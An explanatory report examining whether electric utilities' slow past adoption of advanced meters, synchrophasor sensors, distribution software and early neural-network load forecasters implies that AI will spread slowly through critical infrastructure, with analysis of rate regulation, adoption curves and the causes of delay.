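# What utilities' slow adoption of software implies about the spread of AI into critical infrastructure

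## What is being inferred from utilities, and why does it matter?

Electric, gas and water utilities run networks that almost everyone depends on, and they have often adopted digital equipment and software long after it first worked. Some writers on artificial intelligence infer from this history that operators of critical infrastructure will also adopt AI slowly, and that the delay will make the public safer. Others expect the pressures now on utilities to end this pattern of slow adoption. Judging between these views requires knowing how utilities get their money, which of their computers are connected to physical equipment, and what "using AI" can mean in a control room.

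### How a regulated utility recovers its costs

A regulated utility supplies electricity, gas or water, and a public regulator sets or limits its prices and profit. The usual justification is natural monopoly: one set of wires or pipes can serve a town more cheaply than two, so competition tends to leave a single company, which could then charge whatever it wanted. *Electricity Regulation in the US* (2018), a primer from the non-profit Regulatory Assistance Project, explains that the utility accepts a duty to serve and the regulator approves prices that cover the cost of that service plus a reasonable return for investors. About three quarters of Americans buy their power from investor-owned utilities, which are private companies under state regulation. Consumer-owned utilities largely regulate themselves, though many of the same methods apply to them.

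The regulator's main task is to work out how much revenue the company needs in a year. The association of American state regulators, in NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, gives the formula:

RR = r × RB + O&M + D + T

RR is the revenue requirement and r is the authorised rate of return. RB is the rate base, which is the original cost of the utility's long-lived assets minus depreciation to date. O&M stands for operation and maintenance, D for depreciation and amortisation, and T for taxes. Computers and software count towards the rate base alongside poles and power plants, so a utility can earn a return on software it buys as a long-lived asset. It recovers ordinary operating expenses, such as wages and consultants' fees, dollar for dollar but earns no profit on them.

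Suppose a utility spends $100 million on a new control system and writes it off evenly over ten years. At a return of 8.3%, the rate the Regulatory Assistance Project uses in its illustration, customers would pay $8.3 million for the return and $10 million for depreciation in the first year, leaving taxes aside. The return then shrinks each year as the undepreciated balance falls. The regulator authorises this return but doesn't guarantee it, and the company has to win approval for the spending before customers pay anything towards it.

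A utility seeks approval for its costs in a rate case, the proceeding in which a regulator decides which costs customers will pay for, and at what return. Michigan Public Service Commission's *Rate Case Issue Brief* (2018) describes the process. The company files testimony and exhibits, which commission staff, consumer advocates and large customers can challenge through cross-examination. Michigan's commissioners must decide within ten months, and a utility may file no more than once a year. The company has to prove that each cost is needed, reasonable and prudent. If it fails to do so for any item, the commission leaves that item out of the rates. The commission calls these exclusions, known as disallowances, "fairly common". From 2013 to 2017, Michigan's utilities asked for increases of $1.53 billion and received $857 million, or about 56%. The gap doesn't measure rejected purchases alone,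 because a rate case also sets the rate of return, which NARUC ranks among the most controversial issues.

An investment must pass two tests to enter the rate base. It must be "used and useful", which means that it is providing service and that without it costs would be higher or service worse. It must also be prudent, which means that management acted reasonably on what it knew, or should have known, at the time. When a regulator disallows a cost as imprudent, it finds that the company should not have spent the money, or should not have spent it in that way, and that shareholders must therefore bear the loss. If the regulator disallowed $30 million of the control system above, customers would pay about $12.8 million in the first year instead of $18.3 million, and investors would never recover the $30 million. In practice, the Regulatory Assistance Project notes, a utility's spending is often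 presumed prudent until somebody produces evidence against it.

In one New York case, a utility's shareholders had to pay for a failed software project. Central Hudson, a gas and electric company in the Hudson Valley, replaced its billing software in 2021 and ran into serious trouble. Shortly before the changeover, one employee wrote in a chat, "I am def not ready for go live", according to New York Focus' *Amid Billing Fiasco, Hudson Valley Utility Pushes for Steep Gas and Electric* (2023). In December 2022 the staff of the state's Department of Public Service concluded that the spending on the upgrade was "clearly imprudent" and asked the commission to open a prudence proceeding. NY1's *Central Hudson agrees to $64.6 million settlement* (2024) reports that the dispute was settled in June 2024. According to Ulster County's list of the terms, shareholders must pay the more than $35.3 million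 that the company had spent on repairing the system, plus $4 million into a customer fund. The company also agreed not to contest about $8.75 million in penalties for poor customer service. The settlement is weaker evidence than a formal disallowance, since the commission never had to rule on each item.

### Office systems and operational technology

Central Hudson's software failure caused its customers a great deal of stress over their bills. It did not cut off their power, because billing runs on office systems, which handle documents, money, customers and staff. A utility's other kind of computing is operational technology. NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines this as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. On a power grid, it includes the sensors on a transformer, the controllers in a substation and the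 supervisory software that operators use to monitor the network and send it commands.

Engineers often picture the two as a stack called the Purdue Model, with field devices at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. In December 2025, the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and partners in five other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which describes where AI fits in this stack. Predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3, where they spot faults or estimate when a machine will need maintenance. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the company's operational network.

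However, a model's position in the stack does not determine how much it controls, and it matters less for safety than how the model's output is used. A small model inside a substation controller may only raise an alarm, while a forecast that analysts produce on an office computer may determine which power stations run tomorrow.

### Four levels of AI use

That suggests sorting AI in utilities by the distance between its output and the equipment.

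| Level | What the AI does | Example on the grid | Who decides what happens to equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office use | Helps staff write, search, code or answer customers | Drafting a report for the regulator | Nobody, since the AI has no link to equipment |
| Advisory use | Gives forecasts or recommendations to the people who run the system | Forecasting tomorrow's electricity load | Operators, who weigh the forecast with other information |
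| Approved action | Proposes a particular action on equipment | Proposing a switching step to isolate a line for repair | A person, who approves or rejects the step |
| Closed-loop control | Acts on equipment without approval of each action | Regulating voltage by adjusting transformers and capacitors | The software, within limits that engineers set |

An error in a draft report is embarrassing, but a colleague may catch it. A load forecast that is too low can leave operators short of generation, though they have hours to notice and respond. A wrong switching step is more dangerous because it could energise a line on which a crew is working, and the person approving it is the main defence. In closed-loop control, an error reaches the equipment before a person sees it, and CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. In guidance that is not legally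 binding, the agencies advise owners and operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and they write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

Approved action and closed-loop control are less distinct than they appear in the table. An operator who receives a long run of good proposals may start approving them without checking them closely, and the utility could then lose most of the scrutiny that approval was meant to provide. CISA and ASD's ACSC list overreliance and the loss of manual skills among the risks of bringing AI into operations.

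Closed-loop control is also well established. Protective relays trip circuit breakers in a fraction of a second without human approval, and industrial controllers run fixed logic all day. Engineers can read and test that logic. A learned model derives its behaviour from data, which makes its failures harder to predict and its decisions harder to audit. So the question of whether AI will enter the control room is usually about whether utilities will let learned models do work that fixed rules or trained operators do now.

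The statement "utilities use AI" therefore means little unless the speaker names the level, because it is true both of a company whose lawyers use a chatbot and of one that controls voltage with a neural network. Tyler Lancaster, a venture investor with a commercial interest in the subject, gives a typical list in Power Magazine's *AI for Utilities*: models that find damaged equipment in drone images, models that forecast demand, and tools that help customers manage their consumption. The first two are advisory uses, and the third is mostly office use. He also writes that AI helps utilities "maintain system balance", which could mean anything from showing an operator a chart to controlling a battery automatically.

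### From invention to diffusion

A second set of distinctions concerns time. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) separates four processes that people often treat as one when they talk casually about "AI progress". Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models or, for the grid, a better way of training forecasting models. Innovation is the development of products and applications from those methods, such as a vendor's control-room software. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the technology, as when one utility buys that software and runs it. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. In this example, it would be the software's spread across the more than 3,000 utilities in the American electricity industry, which could lag the invention by many years. The adoption lag is the time between a technology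 becoming available and some stated share of organisations using it, so a figure for the lag is meaningless without the share.

Estimates of how fast AI is spreading in general depend heavily on what they count. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and judge that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt such comparisons because these leave out how intensively people use the technology and how much more a computer cost. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey is now two years old and its figures are surely out of date, but the measurement problem remains. It is worse for utilities, because a survey can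 count both a licence for office software and a model in a substation as "adoption".

### The inference, step by step

With these terms in place, the argument from utilities to AI runs as follows:

1. Utilities adopted earlier digital equipment and software slowly.
2. The causes of that slowness persist.
3. AI is subject to the same causes.
4. Other safety-critical sectors resemble utilities in the respects that matter.
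5. Therefore AI will spread slowly through critical infrastructure.
6. Slow spread lowers the risk to the public.

The opening premise is a historical claim that one can check against dates and installation counts. The claim that the causes persist is harder to check, because one must first know what the causes were. If rate cases and prudence reviews held utilities back, both are still in place. If utilities waited because flat demand gave them no reason to hurry, that cause has already weakened. By Lancaster's figures, American electricity consumption has grown by roughly 1.7% a year since 2020, compared with 0.1% a year in the decade before.

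The third premise assumes that AI goes through the same purchasing and review steps as earlier software. This is true of a control system that a utility must buy, justify and defend before a regulator, but it may not be true of a chatbot that an engineer opens in a browser. Hospitals and airlines resemble utilities in working under strict safety rules, but they don't recover their software costs through rate cases, so evidence about the effects of rate cases doesn't apply to them. The conclusion in step 5 also has to specify a level of use, since office use could spread quickly through every utility in the country while closed-loop control by learned models hardly spreads at all.

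The last step is a separate claim, because steps 1 to 4 are reasons to expect slow adoption and don't show whether it is good. Someone could accept that AI will reach control rooms slowly and still think the delay harmful, for instance because it leaves old and fragile equipment in service, or could agree that delay protects the public but doubt that there will be much of it. The inference from slow spread to lower risk needs a further assumption about where the danger comes from. Narayanan and Kapoor provide one, writing that the benefits and risks of AI arise primarily from deployment, meaning its use in the world, rather than its development. If an important part of the danger comes from elsewhere, such as attackers who use AI against a utility that has none, caution inside the utility does not remove that part.

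The answer matters for policy because it affects how much time governments have to act. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. If ordinary regulation and procurement already slow AI's spread into the most dangerous equipment, waiting is less risky. If those processes weaken under pressure, or AI bypasses them, a government that counted on the delay will have prepared for the wrong problem.

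Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutional friction to keep the spread of AI slow wherever errors have grave consequences. This friction is the delay caused by regulation, approval, procurement, liability and organisational habit. They think AI's major effects will unfold over decades, which would give people and institutions time to adapt.

The opposing view is that rising electricity demand, competition and AI itself will outweigh the caution utilities showed in adopting earlier software. On this view, the past record comes from a time when utilities could wait, so it is a poor guide to what they will do when they have to move quickly.

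## How long have utilities taken to adopt digital technology?

The argument from utilities to AI rests on the premise that utilities adopted earlier technology slowly. Advanced meters are the best test of this premise because US federal agencies have counted them since 2007. An advanced meter records a customer's electricity use at least hourly and sends the readings to the utility at least daily. The official counts exclude older meters that someone has to read in person, as well as an intermediate kind that transmits billing data in one direction only.

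### Advanced meters in the United States

A 2005 law requires the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity sales, to report on these meters every year. The figures below come from FERC's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025), and each is for the end of December. The last column, calculated from the share p, makes speeds of adoption easier to compare.

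| Year | Advanced meters (millions) | All meters (millions) | Share, p | ln(p/(1−p)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 6.7 | 144.4 | 4.7% | −3.01 |
| 2009 | 12.8 | 147.8 | 8.7% | −2.35 |
| 2011 | 37.3 | 144.5 | 25.8% | −1.06 |
| 2012 | 43.2 | 145.3 | 29.7% | −0.86 |
| 2013 | 51.9 | 138.1 | 37.6% | −0.51 |
| 2014 | 58.5 | 144.3 | 40.5% | −0.38 |
| 2015 | 64.7 | 150.8 | 42.9% | −0.29 |
| 2016 | 70.8 | 151.3 | 46.8% | −0.13 |
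| 2017 | 78.9 | 152.1 | 51.9% | 0.08 |
| 2018 | 86.8 | 154.1 | 56.4% | 0.26 |
| 2019 | 94.8 | 157.2 | 60.3% | 0.42 |
| 2020 | 103.1 | 159.7 | 64.6% | 0.60 |
| 2021 | 111.2 | 162.8 | 68.3% | 0.77 |
| 2022 | 119.3 | 165.0 | 72.3% | 0.96 |
| 2023 | 128.4 | 167.2 | 76.8% | 1.20 |

Advanced meters first made up more than half of meters in the United States in 2017, ten years after the data series begins. At the end of 2023, almost a quarter of all American meters were still an older type.

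New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow while few people have the product, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again when only the holdouts remain. The usual formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the date when the share reaches one half, and k sets the speed of adoption. Rearranging the formula gives ln(p/(1−p)) = k(t − t₀), which is a straight line. If adoption follows a logistic curve, the last column of the table rises by k every year, and any two dates are enough to find k. A share of 10% corresponds to −2.20 and a share of 90% to +2.20, so going from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/k years.

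From 2009 to 2014 the column rises from −2.35 to −0.38, or about 0.39 a year. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% takes about 11 years. From 2013 to 2023 it rises from −0.51 to 1.20, or about 0.17 a year, and the same increase takes about 26 years. Both periods cover the same product and industry, and they overlap by a year. The main difference is that the earlier period includes years when federal grants from 2009 were helping to pay for meters.

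Fitting the faster curve at the end of 2014 would have produced a forecast that advanced meters would reach 90% by the middle of 2021 and 96% by the end of 2023. The actual share at the end of 2021 was only 68.3%.

The slower figure is also a rough estimate, because it uses only the two end points and assumes that k stays constant between them and that every meter will eventually be an advanced one. That last assumption is doubtful, since customers in some states can refuse the meter. A 2025 Colorado law requires utilities to tell residential customers before installation that they can refuse. If a tenth of all meters never changed, k for 2013 to 2023 would be about 0.21, and the rise from 10% to 90% of the lower ceiling would take 21 years instead of 26.

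The later years may not follow an S-curve. Utilities added between 6 and 9 million advanced meters in each year after 2013, and a straight line between the 2013 and 2023 shares fits every year in between more closely than the logistic curve does. On the straight line, the share takes about 20 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

A steady national total makes sense because it combines many utilities' separate decisions. Utilities, rather than households, mostly choose the meters. A utility usually gets its regulator's approval and then replaces all its meters within a few years. Kentucky Power, for example, won approval in July 2025 and plans to start installing in 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. PacifiCorp's installations in Utah made up about half of the more than 1.6 million advanced meters added across the eight Mountain states in 2023. Much of the lag lies in the years before a company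 starts installing.

Regions have adopted advanced meters at very different times, so an average across them describes none of them well. FERC's *2018 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2018) put these meters' share of all meters at 86% on the Texas grid in 2016 and at 10% in the north-eastern region. Seven years later, the share was only 25.4% in New England, compared with 90.1% across Texas and its three neighbouring states.

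The early figures also need some caution. According to FERC's notes, the number of customers was used in place of the number of meters until 2013, when utilities first reported all their meters. The total then fell from 145.3 to 138.1 million, which raised that year's share. With the previous year's total, the share would have been 35.7% instead of 37.6%, and the 26-year figure would drop to about 25. For December 2011, FERC's own survey has slightly more advanced meters than the table but a much larger total, which gives a share of 22.9%. These corrections are small compared with the gap between 11 years and 26.

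### Time-stamped sensors on the transmission grid

A disturbance on long-distance transmission lines can spread from one region to another within seconds. In the 1980s, engineers developed the phasor measurement unit, a sensor that lets operators watch this happen. It records the size of the voltage and current waves on a line and their phase, the point each wave has reached in its cycle. It timestamps these readings, called synchrophasors, using a common clock, usually supplied by GPS satellites, so that engineers can compare readings from substations hundreds of miles apart.

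Phasor measurement units were a large improvement over existing equipment. A conventional supervisory system reports once every one to four seconds and timestamps the data only on arrival, according to *Phasor Measurement Units (PMU) and Wide Area Monitoring Systems (WAMS)* (Follum, 2024). Phasor units send 30 to 60 measurements a second.

Utilities bought very few phasor measurement units for about two decades. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the grid in the Pacific Northwest, installed some as stand-alone recorders in four substations in the early 1990s. In 2009 North America still had only around 166 networked research-grade units, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Progress, Next Steps on Improving the Reliability* (2016). Projects with federal money then added 1,380. NASPI (2014), the industry and government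 group that promotes the technology, counted over 1,000 units in March 2014, and the department reported nearly 2,000 in 2016, about twelve times the 2009 total.

These counts can't be converted into a share comparable with the one for meters, because a grid doesn't need a phasor unit at every substation. Follum says that where the units are placed matters more than how many there are, and that a few can have a big effect. Coverage is a better measure, and by that measure the change looks nearly complete. The U.S. Department of Energy estimated that by 2016 the units installed with federal money gave operators a view of the transmission systems serving about 88% of American electricity demand.

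Local distribution networks, which carry power from substations to customers, have been slower to adopt phasor units. *Review of Advancements in Synchrophasor Measurement Applications*, published in December 2025 by CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, describes the use of phasor units on these networks as still emerging. Four decades after the device was invented, it is still new to distribution networks, often at companies where it is standard elsewhere on the grid.

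### Software for distribution networks

Phasor units and meters are physical objects, so people can count how many utilities have installed. The software that runs a distribution network is more relevant to the debate about AI, but there is much less evidence on how quickly utilities have adopted it.

Utilities have usually built up this software in stages. NREL's *Advance Distribution Management System (ADMS)* (2025), a presentation from a federal energy laboratory, puts supervisory systems first, followed by outage management systems. An advanced distribution management system joins these tools to a computer model of the network. It can then estimate conditions where no sensor exists and suggest or carry out switching to restore power after a fault.

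The most useful adoption figure comes from a 2017 survey by the market research firm Newton-Evans. Power Magazine reported that 46% of the North American utilities surveyed, and 65% of the investor-owned ones, either had such a system or planned to have one by 2019. These numbers are upper limits on actual adoption, because they include utilities that only intended to buy the software, and such plans often slip. Budgets also suggest that many utilities had modest ambitions, since 44% of respondents expected to spend less than $500,000 on the software over three years.

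One obstacle was the utilities' own records. The software relies on a model of which wires connect to which transformers, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found that the maps utilities use to build this model were incomplete, inaccurate or both. A utility can buy the software in a year and then spend far longer correcting the data. In 2025 NREL still described the move to advanced systems as a transition, and it listed data management, integration and organisational readiness as common difficulties.

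Utilities also buy software to coordinate devices that customers own, such as rooftop solar panels, batteries and car chargers. This software is newer, and no one seems to publish a count of it comparable to FERC's count of meters, so any statement about how quickly utilities have adopted it rests on examples.

### Neural networks in the 1990s

Utilities also have a three-decade record with machine learning. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, sponsored a program called ANNSTLF (Artificial Neural Network Short-Term Load Forecaster). A neural network is a model that adjusts its internal weights until its outputs match past data. ANNSTLF used several of them to forecast hourly electricity demand up to seven days ahead, taking account of temperature and humidity. Another network estimated the hourly temperatures from the previous day's readings and the next day's predicted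 high and low.

ANNSTLF spread quickly at first. An early EPRI report said that twenty utilities had implemented the system, though only "several" used it on-line, in daily operation. A 1997 paper titled *ANNSTLF* put the number of utilities at 32, in the United States and Canada. A 1998 paper with the same title (Khotanzad, Afkhami-Rohani and Maratukulam) put it at 35 by November of that year and described the program as widely accepted by the industry.

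McMenamin and Monforte (1998) were more reserved, writing in *Short Term Energy Forecasting with Neural Networks* that utilities were only "beginning" to use neural networks for day-ahead forecasts. Both descriptions are defensible. The 35 companies, some of them Canadian, equal about 1% of the more than 3,000 utilities in the United States. However, many of those utilities are small distributors with little reason to make their own hourly demand forecasts, so the share among companies that needed the program was certainly higher. The published counts come from the program's developers and sponsor, who had an interest in reporting a large number. The counts also don't show how much operators relied on the forecasts.

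Even so, this case suggests that utilities don't reject learned models on principle. Dozens of them accepted one within a few years of its appearance, decades before the current wave of AI. The model was advisory, ran on load and weather data, and needed no new equipment in the field. Utilities could also check each forecast against actual demand the next day, which is quicker and cheaper than testing most control software.

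### Installation and use

EPRI distinguished between utilities that had implemented ANNSTLF and utilities that ran it daily. The same distinction applies to every technology here, since a company may buy and connect a device but use only a fraction of what it can do.

The best evidence concerns meters. Gold, Waters and York (2020), in *Leveraging Advanced Metering Infrastructure To Save Energy*, surveyed 52 of the largest American electric utilities for the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE), a non-profit research group. They asked about six ways of using meter data to save energy. ACEEE's *Smart Meters Gain Popularity, but Most Utilities Don’t Optimize Their Potential* (2020) reports that 26 utilities used the data to send customers feedback designed to change their habits, and 26 used it for prices that vary by time of day. Only seven analysed it in finer detail, for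 instance to work out which appliances a household was running, and four used it with buildings that adjust their demand in response to signals from the grid.

At first only Portland General Electric appeared to have all six uses. Gold and colleagues later added Southern California Edison. Some of the utilities with few or no uses may have had few advanced meters. Utility Dive notes that the comparison of the most common programmes covered utilities where at least 25% of meters were advanced.

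The unused data could have helped save energy. Pacific Gas & Electric found that using meter data to choose homes for a retrofit programme could save 3.5 times as much energy in those homes as in others. But ACEEE judged utilities by energy efficiency, which it exists to promote, and the companies had mostly bought the meters for another reason. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Leveraging AMI Networks and Data* (2019) explains that the original business cases rested on ending manual meter reading and avoiding service-truck trips. A utility that achieved those savings was using its meters for their main purpose, even if it ignored most of the data. ACEEE's criticism is stronger where companies had also promised energy savings to get the spending approved, as many did when they applied for federal grants.

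Use has grown since then but remains far behind installation. FERC reports that roughly 11% of American electricity customers were on some form of dynamic pricing in 2023, when 76.8% of meters were advanced. If all those customers had advanced meters, they would be about one in seven of the customers who could take part. FERC's staff conclude that a shortage of meters may no longer be a primary barrier. Utilities aren't solely responsible for this gap, because regulators have to approve the tariffs and customers often have to choose them. Maine's regulator didn't open an inquiry into whether such prices should be optional or compulsory until August 2024.

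Phasor units show a similar gap, though operators have narrowed it in some places. Investigators needed several months to collect the data after the August 2003 blackout in north-eastern America, but only hours after a disturbance in 2011. An official at the U.S. Department of Energy cited this as a benefit of the new sensors but said their true value lay in real-time use. That value was slow to arrive. In an EPRI survey of 13 companies, the most common applications included analysis after an event and monitoring of the system's condition and voltage stability. *Synchrophasor Data Quality*, from the university-led grid-security project TCIPG, reports that operators widely complained of missing and untrustworthy data even after the industry had installed more than 2,000 units.

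Some companies have since gone much further. Follum describes how San Diego Gas and Electric developed a method that detects a broken power line and cuts its current while the line is still falling, to prevent fires. This is closed-loop control, because no person could approve the action in time. A commercial version is now on sale. The same kind of sensor can provide records for an engineer to read weeks later or trigger an automatic response within about a second, so we can't tell from the number of installed sensors how utilities use them.

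### Weaknesses of the record

Most of the good numbers describe hardware. FERC's series covers installed meters but not the programs that process their readings. Even the hardware figures include much more than equipment. Follum cites a 2014 federal study that put the cost of installing each phasor unit at $40,000 to $180,000, and he notes that the equipment typically makes up less than 5% of that. The rest goes to communications, security and labour. Software that runs on existing computers avoids some of these costs but adds others, such as correcting network maps. The speed at which crews replaced meters is therefore weak evidence of how fast a utility could install an AI model that needs no crews.

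The results of surveys of use depend on who fills in the form. Southern California Edison first told ACEEE that it had one use for its meter data, but later showed that it had all six. Such a large error from one of the country's biggest utilities suggests that some other entries may also be wrong.

Failures are even harder to count. The problems with Central Hudson's billing system became public because customers complained and regulators investigated, but a company that quietly drops a pilot project leaves little public record. In *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) write that researchers have tried to apply AI to power systems for more than 30 years and that most of the proposed techniques never came into real use. They also describe operators who switch off all or part of a tool because it raises false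 alarms, though a survey of installations would still count that tool.

This omission makes utilities look faster than they were. Histories of adoption cover the products that eventually succeeded, and a product that no utility adopted has no adoption date to include in the average. But some of those products deserved to fail. Cassiadoro and colleagues list techniques that nobody had tested at the scale of a real grid, or on data from rare emergencies. Rejecting those was not the kind of slowness that should worry the public.

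The measured adoption time depends heavily on the starting date. Phasor units took about 30 years to cover most of the American transmission grid if we count from their invention in the 1980s, but only about seven if we count from 2009. The number of units in 2009 is also uncertain. The Department of Energy counted 166 networked units and NASPI counted 200. *Synchrophasor Applications for Wide Area Monitoring and Control*, from ISGAN, an international network of governments, gives "fewer than 500", apparently using a broader definition. From a baseline of 500, the number grew only about fourfold by 2016.

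The longer measure includes some delay that utilities did not cause. NASPI describes the 2009 units as research-grade and the nearly 1,700 it counted later as production-grade, which suggests that the product utilities eventually bought in bulk was not the one available in the 1990s. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, part of those 30 years was innovation and only the rest was adoption. Adoption dates for meters also depend on which version of the technology is counted. Kentucky Power is replacing digital meters that already send billing data automatically, so counting those meters would date the company's adoption of digital metering much earlier than FERC's series does.

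## What made utilities slow, and what has made them fast?

The slow spread of advanced meters is a guide to the spread of AI only if the causes of that delay still exist and would slow AI too. In each of the five main causes, a rule or business arrangement gives managers good reason to wait.

### Five causes of delay

A regulated utility earns a profit on equipment but not on running costs, so a manager choosing between a new transformer and a software subscription that would make the old one last longer has a reason to buy the transformer. Fixed prices between rate cases weaken this incentive, because the company keeps any running costs it saves until the next case. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Rose and Joskow, 1988) describes this lag as a strong incentive to invest in cost-saving technology. Savings on running costs also make room for capital spending. According to Latitude Media,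 Josh Wong, whose firm ThinkLabs sells AI to grid planners, told a conference that each dollar of operating cost saved typically lets a utility spend six to eight dollars on capital. His arithmetic is plausible. With an 8.3% return and 30 years of depreciation, a dollar of equipment adds about 11.6 cents to the first year's bills before taxes, so a dollar saved pays for up to $8.60 of equipment without raising bills. The preference for equipment slows AI more than older software when vendors sell the AI as a cloud service, because a subscription normally counts as a running cost. It hardly affects AI that comes inside equipment the utility owns.

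The same manager must also weigh the risk of disallowance. *Adoption of smart grid technologies by electric utilities* (Dedrick, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2014) explains that in many states a utility asks to recover the cost of an investment only after making it, and that the "used and useful" test then counts against newer technology whose usefulness is uncertain. The possible gain is small compared with the possible loss. If the authorised return on the $100 million control system described earlier exceeds what investors require by one percentage point, the surplus comes to about $5.5 million over ten years, before discounting. An 18% chance of a $30 million disallowance would cancel it. The sum at risk on a cheap office tool is too small to matter, but in the control room the risk deters AI more than ordinary software, because a learned model's benefits and failures are harder to specify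 in advance. Angela Kassahun of Utilidata, which sells AI for meters, complains that standard benefit-cost tests don't account for how such systems improve with training. A regulator could fairly answer that customers shouldn't pay for improvements nobody has seen yet.

Budgets and procurement delay purchases even when nobody objects to them. A utility plans its capital spending years ahead, seeks approval, runs a tender and then installs, so a product that appears just after the plan is settled may have to wait for the next one. Travis Jones, a consultant who advises utilities on AI, argues in Power Magazine's *Why AI Pilots Stall Without Operating Discipline* that projects paid for as discretionary innovation, outside the capital plan and the rate case, struggle to survive the next budget. Latitude Media likewise found many utilities running AI pilots and very few going on to full deployment.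 These delays hold back large AI projects about as much as they did earlier software. A model may be out of date by the time it is funded, but it can often run on data and computers the company already has, so it needn't wait for old equipment to wear out. States can also shorten the wait, as Michigan did by creating a process that can approve trials of new technology in 90 days.

Security and reliability rules add work to each change to a control system. Companies that run the North American bulk power system, meaning the large power stations and high-voltage lines, must follow standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). For their more important control computers, they must record the approved configuration, authorise changes to it and check that a change hasn't weakened security. Someone must answer to an auditor if a record is missing, so managers have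 reason to postpone changes or group them together. An AI model that engineers train once and then freeze would require about as much of this work as other software, while one that they retrain every month would require more, since they must check each new version. However, NERC's standards largely leave out local distribution networks, which adopted phasor units later than the transmission grid did, so documentation can't be the main reason for that delay.

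Dependence on a few suppliers slows a utility because its control software, network model and staff training are all built around products that are hard to replace. Ruth Scotti, who used to lead innovation at Consumers Energy in Michigan, told the same conference that new tools are hard to integrate with a utility's existing systems, and that a product that produces much more data could overwhelm them. Companies also wait for common standards because they fear being tied to the wrong vendor. Some utilities held off buying smart meters until the industry had settled standards that let different makers' products work together (Strong, 2017, *The Early Diffusion of Smart Meters in the US Electric Power Industry*). Dependence on suppliers probably slows AI less than it slowed earlier software when the existing supplier adds the AI to a product already in use. It slows start-ups more, partly because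 utilities worry that a vendor will train a model on their data and sell it to another company.

Some delay has simpler explanations, such as scattered data and older tools that already do the job. In 2020 Avangrid, which owns utilities in New York, Maine and Connecticut, kept most of its operational data in Excel spreadsheets and Access databases, spread across three outage management systems. Mark Waclawiak, who led the clean-up, said that a central database and ordinary analytics brought benefits within a year, before his team started using AI. Kevin Jones, who runs the phasor programme at Dominion Energy, said that standard signal processing already extracts what operators need from those sensors. A utility that chooses not to use AI for a job that older mathematics does well shouldn't be counted as a slow adopter.

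### Which utilities adopted first

If these causes matter, they should affect some kinds of utility more than others. Rose and Joskow tested this with data on 144 utilities that built 1,091 steam generating units between 1950 and 1980. They recorded when each utility first used each of two boiler designs that saved fuel by raising steam pressure. The first design, introduced in 1953, ran at about 2,400 pounds per square inch. The second, called "supercritical" and introduced in 1957, ran above 3,206 pounds per square inch and needed more advanced materials. By 1980, 93 of the utilities (65%) had built the 2,400-pound design and 39 (27%) had built a supercritical unit.

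Much of the 27 years that the new designs took to reach 65% had little to do with caution. They improved efficiency by only about 2% to 5%, too little to justify scrapping a working power station. It made sense for a utility to adopt them only when rising demand required it to build, and large companies built more often than small ones. Rose and Joskow compare two utilities that are equally willing to adopt, one with 1,000 megawatts of capacity and one with 100, both growing at 10% a year. If new units come in blocks of 100 megawatts, the large company builds next year and the small one may not build for ten years. Someone who looked only at adoption dates would wrongly conclude that the large company was more innovative.

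To separate willingness from opportunity, they used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a utility adopts in a given year if it hasn't done so already. Their preferred version was:

h(t) = αt^(α−1)e^(Xβ) / (1 + t^α e^(Xβ))

Here t is the number of years since the design appeared, X contains the utility's size, fuel cost and type of ownership, and β measures the effect of each. If α is greater than 1, the chance of adoption first rises and then falls, as one would expect for a technology that is later replaced by a newer one. Rose and Joskow estimated this chance only for years in which a utility built a unit of some kind.

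For the 2,400-pound design, the correction halved the estimated effect of size, though larger companies still adopted earlier. It also uncovered two effects that the simpler models had hidden. Utilities with expensive fuel adopted sooner, and investor-owned utilities adopted sooner than municipal and cooperative ones. In the working paper, the simpler models' estimates for ownership and fuel cost were distorted by a factor of two to four. In the published article, Rose and Joskow (1990), the distortion was at most a factor of two. For supercritical units, size again mattered, but the estimated effects of ownership and fuel cost were too imprecise to interpret.

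The supercritical design also suggests that early adoption is not always a success. In the mid-1970s, utilities that used it ran into poor reliability and unexpectedly high maintenance costs, which seem to have reduced or eliminated the savings. Almost no utility adopted it for the first time after 1975. Companies that had held back, even if only because they didn't need a new power station, lost little by waiting.

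Four decades later, Dedrick and colleagues interviewed 20 people from 12 American utilities in ten states about smart-grid technology and found a more complicated account of what decides adoption, with answers that they sorted into 16 factors. Nine of the companies had installed advanced meters, and five had automated parts of their distribution networks or outage management. The most advanced companies consistently credited leadership by top management. One respondent called the purchase a "belief based investment", because the company expected benefits it had not fully identified or quantified.

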